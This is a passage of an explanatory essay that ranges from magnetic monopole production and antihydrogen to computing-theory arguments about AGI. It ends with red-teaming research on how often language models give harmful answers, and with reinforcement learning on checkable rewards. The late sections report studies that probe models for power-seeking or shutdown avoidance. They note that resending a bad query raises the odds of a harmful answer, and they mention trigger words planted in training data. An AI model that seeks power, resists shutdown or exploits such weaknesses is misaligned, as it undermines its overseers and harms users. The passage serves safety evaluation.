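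More trials do not help when the odds are this small. Cosmic rays hitting all the stars in the visible universe have produced the equivalent of about 10^31 LHC programmes, or roughly 10^48 collisions. Even if every collision would have made a monopole but for these odds, the expected number of monopoles would be 10^-190.

The exponent is rough. Using 0.3 instead of 1/e in the second step would give about 10^-284, though no experiment could detect the difference. More seriously, the argument may not hold at all, since nobody has proved it for monopoles. The best support is a numerical calculation by Demidov and Levkov (2011), in *Soliton-antisoliton pair production in particle collisions*, for a simplified world with one dimension of space. A field there can rest at either of two values, and where it changes from one to the other it forms a "kink", which contains many quanta and can't smooth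 itself out. They found that the chance of two colliding particles making a kink and an antikink is exponentially small and hardly changes at high energies, so a more powerful collider wouldn't help much. They expected other theories to behave similarly, but their method relies partly on a conjecture. Rajantie reports that, as of 2024, nobody had done the calculation for monopoles.

Alexandre and Mavromatos suggest that if monopoles are also subject to a strong new force, carried by a "dark photon", its effects might cancel the suppression. But they choose one of the theory's parameters to make the cancellation work, and they call the connection to any actual composite monopole an open problem. Three months later Mavromatos and two other colleagues described collider production of composite monopoles as unobservable.

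Monopoles that are elementary particles, as in Dirac's original proposal, might avoid the problem because they have no parts to assemble. Rajantie doubts even this, because quantum effects may make an elementary monopole about the same size as a composite one, in which case the two might not differ physically.

### Pulling monopoles out of a magnetic field

In 1951 Julian Schwinger showed that a strong enough electric field creates pairs of electrons and positrons out of empty space. Electricity and magnetism obey matching laws, so a strong enough magnetic field should create monopole pairs, if there are such particles. The pair tunnels through an energy barrier, much as an alpha particle tunnels out of a uranium nucleus. For a steady field B, in units where ħ and c are 1, the number of pairs per unit of volume and time is

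Γ = (g²B²/8π³) × exp(−πM²/gB + g²/4)

where M is the monopole's mass. The exponential stops suppressing production once M is below about √(g³B/4π). In the LHC's own magnets, at around 10 tesla, that is only a few millionths of a GeV. Monopoles that light would have poured out as soon as engineers switched the magnets on. Magnetars, which are neutron stars with fields of up to 10^11 tesla, would have lost their magnetism by now if there were monopoles lighter than about 1 GeV.

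This route avoids the factor of 10^-238 because the field is already one smooth arrangement over a region larger than the monopole, so hundreds of separate quanta don't have to arrange themselves correctly. Being composite is even an advantage for a monopole made this way, according to *MoEDAL search in the CMS beam pipe for magnetic monopoles* (2024). *Opportunities for new physics searches with heavy ions at colliders* (2022) calls this the only known way for a collider to make composite monopoles.

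The strongest known magnetic fields occur at the LHC when two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other. They reach about 10^16 tesla but last only about 10^-26 seconds. In November 2018, Acharya, Alexandre and colleagues (2021, *First experimental search for production of magnetic monopoles via the Schwinger mechanism*) placed 800 kilograms of aluminium blocks near such collisions, because aluminium nuclei should trap monopoles. They then passed the blocks through a superconducting coil and found none. This excluded monopoles with masses up to 75 GeV for one Dirac charge and 70 GeV for two or three. The same experiment, MoEDAL, later cut up and scanned an old beam pipe from CMS, another LHC experiment, which excluded masses up to about 80 GeV for much larger charges. ATLAS searched for monopoles with one Dirac charge in lead collisions from 2023. Mitsou gives its limit as 80 GeV, using a cautious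 estimate of the production rate, while Rajantie gives 120 GeV.

These limits are far lower than the 4,200 GeV from proton collisions, but they are the reliable ones for composite monopoles. Physicists have a well-established formula for monopole production in a steady field, but only approximations for a field that changes as fast as this one. Acharya and colleagues used two approximations, one that ignores how quickly the field changes and one that ignores the monopoles' effects on each other, and based their limits on whichever predicted fewer monopoles.

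But production by the magnetic route also falls exponentially as the monopole's mass M increases. In Rajantie's estimate for lead collisions, it falls as e^(−4M/ω)/M⁵, where ω is about 73 GeV and measures how fast the field changes. A 900 GeV monopole would appear about 6 × 10^24 times less often than an 80 GeV one. Gould and colleagues expect planned improvements at the LHC to reach masses of only 200 to 300 GeV. A collider about seven times as powerful could reach the masses that some theories predict, but the one proposed in Europe wouldn't start for about 40 years.

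### Antihydrogen

Dirac's paper proposing monopoles also predicted the positron. He thought people might make positrons by colliding photons, but wrote that "we should not expect to find any of them in nature". Carl Anderson found one in cosmic rays the next year. Dirac was right that positrons could exist but wrong about which processes make them.

Antihydrogen, an antiproton with a positron orbiting it, took much longer. Dirac also suggested antiprotons in 1931, and by 1933 he had speculated about whole stars made of antimatter. Physicists in Berkeley made the first antiprotons in 1955, and a team at CERN made the first nine atoms of antihydrogen in 1995, 64 years after Dirac suggested antiprotons.

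The CERN team sent fast antiprotons through a jet of xenon gas. Occasionally an antiproton passing a xenon nucleus created an electron and a positron, and very occasionally the positron's speed and direction matched the antiproton's closely enough for the two to form an antihydrogen atom. In 2002 another CERN team, ATHENA, slowed antiprotons down, held them in an electromagnetic trap and mixed them with cold positrons, making at least 50,000 antihydrogen atoms. By 2010 physicists could hold antihydrogen long enough to study it.

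No known law prevents antihydrogen from occurring in nature. Kragh attributes its absence to unfavorable natural conditions. Cosmic rays contain both antiprotons and positrons, but these particles move fast and are surrounded by ordinary matter, which destroys them. A trap instead holds slow antiprotons and positrons in the same place, with nothing else around.

### Materials that bend light the wrong way

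How a material bends light depends on its responses to electric and magnetic fields. Victor Veselago worked out in 1967 that if both responses were negative at the same frequency, light entering the material would bend to the opposite side from usual. Some natural materials have one negative response, but nobody has found a natural material with both.

In the late 1990s John Pendry and his colleagues in Britain calculated that a grid of thin wires could produce the negative electric response, and that an array of small split metal rings could produce the negative magnetic one. David Smith, Sheldon Schultz and their colleagues in San Diego combined the two in 2000. The next year they sent microwaves through a prism of the material and measured them bending in the opposite direction from ordinary refraction. Some physicists argued in 2002 that negative refraction was impossible because it would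 require signals to travel faster than light, but further experiments confirmed the effect.

Kragh says the wait lasted some forty years, but 1967 to 2000 is 33 years. Most of that time was spent waiting for the design, since copper and circuit boards were already common in 1967. Kragh quotes the electrical engineer Ari Sihvola, who wondered whether such materials also exist in nature and people simply haven't searched hard enough. This suggestion is another case of the principle of plenitude, and no search could refute it. It is also hard to think of a natural process that would arrange the rings and wires.

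Antihydrogen and negative refraction support Deutsch's claim that people can achieve whatever is permitted once they have the right knowledge. They also show why it can be a mistake to judge a thing's chances by how rarely it arises on its own, since people (or computer programs) working from a design aren't making random trials. But a design isn't always enough. Physicists know quite well what a grand unified monopole would be like, and still can't make one. Rajantie mentions a proposed collider on the Moon, 11,000 kilometres around, as perhaps the most powerful that extensions of existing technology would allow. It might make monopoles of about 150,000 GeV, several hundred billion times lighter than a grand unified monopole.

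### The physics cases together

| Case | When physicists judged it permitted | Status now | What explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-electrons | Early 1900s | Later theory excludes them | Not permitted |
| Neutrino | 1930 | Seen in 1956 | Enough trials, thanks to nuclear reactors |
| Bomb igniting the atmosphere | Feared in 1942 | Has not happened | No workable route, because heat escapes too fast |
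| Two-electron capture in xenon-124 | 1955 | Seen in 2019 | Enough trials |
| Muon decay into an electron and a photon | 1950s, then again from 1998 | No sighting | Far too few trials |
| Tachyons | 1960s | No sighting | Probably not permitted |
| Materials with negative refraction | 1967 | In laboratories since 2000 | People worked out a design and built it |
| Proton decay | 1970s | No sighting | Not permitted, or too few trials |
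| Grand unified monopoles | 1974 | No sighting | No way to make them now, and inflation may have diluted any old ones |
| Lighter composite monopoles | 1990s | No sighting | Perhaps not permitted, and known routes don't reach the predicted masses |
| Antihydrogen | 1931 | In laboratories since 1995 | People worked out a route and used it |
| Time crystals in equilibrium | 2012 | A theorem excludes them for short-range forces | Not permitted |
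| Driven time crystals | 2016 | In laboratories since 2017 | People worked out a design and built it |

Five of these thirteen things, or 38 percent, have turned up. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a permitted thing turns up, because nobody picked the cases at random. Kragh calls his own selection "to some extent arbitrary", and people who write about the totalitarian principle tend to choose puzzling or famous cases. Suppose physicists had judged a thousand things permitted, and 900 of them had appeared within a few years. A historian looking for interesting cases would draw mostly on the other hundred, and readers would think the maxim usually fails. The bias can also run the other way, because people forget ideas that led nowhere, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

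The percentage also depends on when it is calculated. In 1990 the table would have had ten rows and one success, the neutrino. Antihydrogen and negative refraction would have been among the failures, though the laws of physics have not changed since. "No sighting" means only that nobody has seen the thing yet, and a detector could find a monopole next year.

Even the number of cases is a matter of choice. Physicists have searched for many different decays of the proton, and counting just five of them as separate cases would lower the success rate to 5 in 17. A meaningful rate would require a list of everything physicists considered permitted in, say, 1960, drawn up before anyone knew the results, with every item followed for the same length of time. No such list exists, and it is hard to say what it would include.

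## What computing theory permits and what a search can reach

A program requires only the right sequence of bits, not raw materials, so making a dangerous one means finding it among all possible programs. People who expect that to happen often appeal to three ideas from computing theory. These ideas are about what exists, and none gives a practical way to find it.

### Three claims about what exists

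In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine, given the right program, can do the work of any other, which is called universal computation. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but nobody has found a counterexample. Some problems are beyond all such machines. For example, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

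Deutsch proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis in 1985, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) states it as the claim that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that can. The principle is a widely accepted conjecture about physics, not a theorem.

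If the principle is true and the brain is such a system, some program would behave exactly as a particular brain does. But writing it would require knowing the brain's starting state. Running it could also be impossible in practice, because an ordinary computer generally needs 2^300 numbers to store the exact quantum state of just 300 two-state particles, far more than it could ever hold. A brain has roughly 10^26 particles. A useful simulation could surely leave out most of the detail, but we can't learn from the principle which details to leave out.

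The universal approximation theorem is about neural networks. A simple network with n inputs and k hidden units computes

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where x is the list of inputs, A, b and C contain adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed function applied to each hidden unit. Suppose σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error ε above zero, there are some k, A, b and C for which g(x) is within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region. George Cybenko published an early version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White.

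The theorem puts no limit on k. There are 2^300 possible sets of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions, and so 2^(2^300) possible functions that assign a yes or no to each set. N bits can describe at most 2^N different networks, so nearly all of these functions need a network that takes about 2^300 bits to describe. The functions people care about are probably much simpler, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are.

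Even when the network is small, someone has to find the right numbers to put in it. For example, there is a tiny network that outputs the forgotten password to the locked file whatever its input is, but anyone who could set its numbers would already know the password.

### Searching through all programs

There is a general method of finding programs, though. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a universal search that works for any problem whose answers a computer can check. One version goes like this:

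1. Work in rounds, numbered r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round r, consider every program of at most r bits.
2. Run each program of length L for 2^(r − L) steps, so that every extra bit halves a program's share of the time.
3. Check whatever the programs output, and stop as soon as an answer passes.

If no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another, round r takes at most 2^r steps. Suppose a program of L bits can find and check the answer in t steps. The search runs this program to completion in the first round where 2^(r − L), the number of steps the program gets, is at least t. By then the search has used fewer than 4 × 2^L × t steps, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs, so it is slower than the program by a factor of about 2^L.

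That factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so by theorists' standards universal search is as good as the best possible method. In practice the factor makes it far too slow. Suppose a program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and needs a million steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would run it in a trillionth of a second. But the factor for a 100-bit program is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so the universal search could take around 1.3 × 10^36 steps. That would take the same computer 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Useful programs are rarely as short as 100 bits, and for a one-kilobyte program the factor is about 10^2400.

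The search also needs an automatic check. A computer can check whether a password opens a file, but someone has to try a program to find out whether it can run a company or cure a disease, and each trial takes time.

### Finding a 128-bit key

The right encryption key certainly exists and is easy to check, but finding it by trial and error can be nearly hopeless. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 keys a second, trying them all would take about 10^13 years, and finding the right one would take half that time on average.

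Quantum computers would help less than people often assume. Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm, published in 1996, takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of possibilities, or around 10^19 here. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 460 years, and a hundred such machines would be only ten times faster. Theorists have proved that no quantum method that can only test keys can do much better.

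A search can be far shorter if the problem has structure that the searcher can use. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which gives about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, had only 7 × 10^16 keys, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation's purpose-built machine took 56 hours to break it by trying keys in 1998. People solve cryptograms by hand in minutes because they know that E is the most common letter in English and that a one-letter word is probably "a" or "I", and once they have a few letters right, parts of words start to appear.

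Designers of modern ciphers try to remove all such clues. With a good 128-bit cipher, a key with 127 correct bits produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with none. An attack published in 2011 on AES, the standard that replaced DES, is only about four times faster than trying every 128-bit key, so attackers usually do better to steal the key.

Machine learning depends on structure in the same way. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes the "no free lunch" theorems in its survey. According to these theorems, all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that extrapolates patterns does well in a world where patterns usually continue and badly in one where they usually break. So a learning method can be good only for some kinds of problem, and we can't tell from computing theory alone whether the problems we care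 about are of those kinds.

Computer scientists also don't know whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can be solved quickly. This is the P versus NP question. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post on attempts to settle the question, concludes that nobody has a viable approach yet.

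### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that computing theory rules out human-like AI in practice. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a program for it may exist, but they claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is intractable. By "intractable" they mean NP-hard, which is to say at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows as a fixed power of their size.

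They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. She draws pairs from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. Her problem, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

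Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like, so A only has to beat random guessing by ε(n). Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than one over some power of n. For example, if the only behaviours are "yes" and "no" and one of them is right each time, then with n = 10,000 and ε(n) = 1/n², A has to be right only 50.000001 percent of the time.

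The proof uses an artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. They promise that either some efficient program within the limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

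1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give it the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.
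5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Encryption can make perfectly predictable labels look random. Suppose each string is a message, and its label is the first bit of the message after encryption with a secret 128-bit key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but to anyone without the key, the labels look like coin tosses, however many examples they see.

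van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks human-like, and that rigorous tests will expose it.

### Whose behaviour?

The flaw is in the second step of the argument, where D stops being human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof works only if the learning method must handle every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from, including encrypted bits. But Ingenia needs a method that works on just one distribution, the human one, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. The proof shows only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

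To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also imply that no program can learn to classify these photographs, which a neural network was already doing well in 2012. ImageNet has a fixed size, however, and intractability is about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. He therefore gives a second example, learning to tell bright images from dark ones by their average brightness, which is easy at any size.

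The 2012 network succeeded partly because of its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. It applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, which suits photographs because an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Such a network would be useless for predicting encrypted bits. Guerzhoy says that suitable biases for learning general intelligence might not exist or might never be found, but nobody has proved either.

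van Rooij and colleagues do have the beginnings of an answer. They argue that human thought has no fixed range, and that with pen and paper people can in principle compute anything computable. In that case human behaviour might include the hard functions after all. For example, a patient person could encrypt messages by hand. Guerzhoy replies that nobody has shown that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the person's working. If the working and the key are both kept secret, the output may well be impossible to predict, but a person who saw only the messages and the output couldn't predict it either.

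Guerzhoy is right that the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour as such, though he doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that human-level AI isn't inevitable just because it is possible. But they also demand a proof that a tractable method exists and that somebody has it. That demand is reasonable when someone claims human-level AI is inevitable, but far too strict when they claim only that it is likely.

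Even if the theorem were sound, it would matter less for dangerous capabilities. A program that breaks into computer networks only has to get in, not behave like a person, and a computer can often check whether it succeeded.

### Models that nobody can obtain

Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
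2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system, either by writing equations or by training a neural network.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

They don't think the mind contains anything beyond physics. Their point about existence proofs is sound, since neither the universal approximation theorem nor the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle shows how to obtain the model.

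Premise 3 needs more than that, and Landgrebe and Smith support it with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals at one moment. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

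Machine learning usually assumes that the future will resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life isn't like that, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later. That is true, but it doesn't mean that a system will fail. Even Peters's game is easy to model. A program that risks a quarter of its money each round has its wealth multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, and because the product of those numbers is above 1, its money typically grows by about 0.6 percent a round. Landgrebe and Smith say that such simple examples don't carry over to real complex systems, and they may be right. But then their argument depends on the complexity of those systems, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that nobody can model them well enough.

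The difficulty for premise 3 lies in "well enough". Weather forecasters have no complete model of the atmosphere, but their forecasts for the next few days are useful. Landgrebe and Smith themselves stress that brains cope with new situations. A brain is a physical system with finite experience, so at least one such system can learn from the past well enough to handle a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why a computer can't do the same. Our inability to write down a full model of the brain doesn't explain it, since brains don't contain full models of themselves.

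Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines won't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data, but this prediction has failed. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the solutions can't have been in the data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a war. That would save their claim about general intelligence, but software and much of engineering also have fairly fixed rules, and a system good only at those could still be dangerous. They accept that language models are already very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

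Much of the paper is about flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which would raise their scores. But OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flaws would have lowered the model's score. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

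### What evolution found

Evolution has already produced general intelligence without a designer or a model of the result. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses this against people who think that producing human-level language is intractable. He argues that if it is intractable and a physical process on Earth did it anyway, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This leaves out the possibility that a kind of problem is intractable in general but easy in a particular case, a point he himself made against the Ingenia theorem.

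Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two arguments that use evolution to support the feasibility of AI. The first is that engineers could produce AI by recreating evolution on a computer. The second is that blind evolution's success is evidence that the problem isn't very hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. Both assume that intelligence wasn't exceedingly hard for evolution to produce.

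To estimate the cost of recreating evolution, they count neurons:

1. There are about 10^19 insects in the world. With as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5 each, they have 10^24 between them.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Simulating a billion years in one year means running 10^25 neurons at a billion times normal speed.
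4. Simulating a neuron for one second takes somewhere between about one operation and 10^10, depending on the level of detail.

Multiplying these figures gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations a second for a year, though Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end at 10^31. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, since evolution also selected for things like immune systems, but nobody knows by how much. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

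Assuming that evolution found intelligence easily has the same problem as treating our own survival as evidence that colliders are safe. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who wonders how easily it evolves would still live on a planet where it did. So we may not be able to infer from our existence alone whether it was easy.

Philosophers disagree about whether your own existence is evidence about how many people exist. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand exist, each alone in a numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Your existence is then no evidence about how the coin landed, but if you learn that your room number is ten or below, the smaller group becomes 100 times as likely as the larger one. Under the self-indication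 assumption, your existence favors the larger group by 100 to 1, and learning that your number is ten or below brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of about 10^1000, because that many times more planets would then have observers like us. This factor would be decisive, but many people find other consequences of the assumption absurd. For example, anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance of infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that they exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, we need other evidence to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

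Some of that evidence comes from animals outside our own line of descent, which didn't need to be clever for us to exist. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use separately. So did crows. A crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to get at a bucket of food. Getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals therefore doesn't seem to have taken extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so such luck might have been needed earlier, for neurons to evolve. It might also have been needed later, between clever animals and humans.

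The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is also evidence of how many "hard" steps it required. A step in evolution is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps in a row, the chance of finishing them all by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Intelligence took about 80 percent of the Earth's habitable period to evolve, so among planets where it evolves at all, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is about 0.8^n. That share is 21 percent for seven hard steps and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one of them came in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

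But we can't tell from the timing how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that a person has one hour to pick, and supposes we hear only about the people who opened them all. Those people will have spent perhaps 15 minutes on a lock, whether it normally takes 100 hours or a million years. Two or three steps of almost any difficulty would fit the Earth's history.

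AI developers don't have to repeat those steps, however unlikely they were. They train language models on text written by people, so their search starts with what evolved brains have already produced. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Even the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's figures, 10^31 operations a second for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^38, a million billion times as many. GPT-3 was far from human-level, so the two searches didn't produce equal results, but developers have since built much more capable models without simulating evolution.

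## What sampling and training bring out of AI models

A language model writes its answer one token (a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has just calculated, so the same query can get a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next. Each query is therefore a trial, and a widely used model gets billions of queries a day.

### One in a million

Suppose a model does something harmful in one query out of a million on average. The trial formula gives a 63 percent chance that this happens at least once in a million queries, and a 99.995 percent chance in ten million. At a billion queries a day, it would happen about a thousand times a day. But a developer who tries 1,000 queries before release has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it. Under the 3/n rule, the developer would have to run about three million queries without seeing the harm to conclude that its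 rate is probably below one in a million.

The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. An average risk of one in a million could mean that every query has that chance of going wrong, or that one query in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance and the rest have none. In the second case, anyone who finds a bad query can send it 100 times and have a 63 percent chance that it goes wrong at least once, compared with 0.01 percent if the risk is spread evenly.

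### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour. They measured it in three ways. The method that takes the least computation is to pick one specific harmful answer in advance and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of the answer's tokens. This needs no sampling, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words. They also measured the probability of just the most informative word, given everything before it. The third method is to sample a hundred or more answers to the same query and count the harmful ones, which is the most realistic but takes the most computation.

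A developer who has measured 1,000 queries wants to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate a hundred-year flood from thirty years of records, and they use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Jones and colleagues applied it like this:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
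2. Take the ten highest scores, and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the top end is close to a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
3. Fit the line and extend it to S = 1/n. This gives the score that about one query in n will exceed, ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
4. Convert that score back into a probability.

On this line, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If this continues, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries, 3.4 at 100,000 and 1.9 at ten million, where the worst query draws a harmful answer more than 1 percent of the time. The developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers in the original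 test.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write many queries asking for help with 19 hazardous substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for much larger sets. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
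| Share of queries above a set danger level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A few bad misses account for much of the 50-fold error. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to make a prediction for 90,000. The extreme-value method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, against 72 percent for the bell curve.

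Jones and colleagues ran a similar test on behaviour that nobody asks for. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a business might write, and multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their estimates of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for estimates based on a bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no test instructions had pushed the probability above 50 percent, the errors were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the bell curve, so the advantage was small. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do.

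The forecasts depend on ten data points, so an unusual test set can change the slope of the fitted line. They also rely on later queries resembling the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. A line fitted to ordinary queries cannot predict a behaviour that depends on a cue absent from all of them, such as a code word that someone planted in the training data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a day's use of a popular model means extrapolating by a factor of a million or more.

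### Training with checkable rewards

Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, a language model gives every text that fits its length limit a probability above zero. Its support, the set of outputs it could produce, therefore includes every short proof and every short computer virus, and sampling could in principle bring out any of them. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, but if it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of writing a particular 1,000-token answer is 10^-5000. So when researchers argue about whether training extends a model's support, they mean the outputs it could produce in a feasible number of tries.

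Much of the argument is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which developers use to improve models at mathematics and programming. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks them and gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two out of eight are right, the right answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.
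4. The training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

If every answer in the group is wrong, the model has no difference between answers to learn from. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would turn up in only about one in 62,500 groups of 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems just beyond its ability, where it most needs new methods.

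To compare models before and after this training, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The trial formula would give this if they knew the chance that a single answer is right. Since they don't, they sample n answers, count the c right ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 right answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k is a rough measure of what the model can do at all.

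### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR raised accuracy on the first try, but that the base model (the model before RLVR) usually did better given enough tries. These are their results for a model with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

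| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

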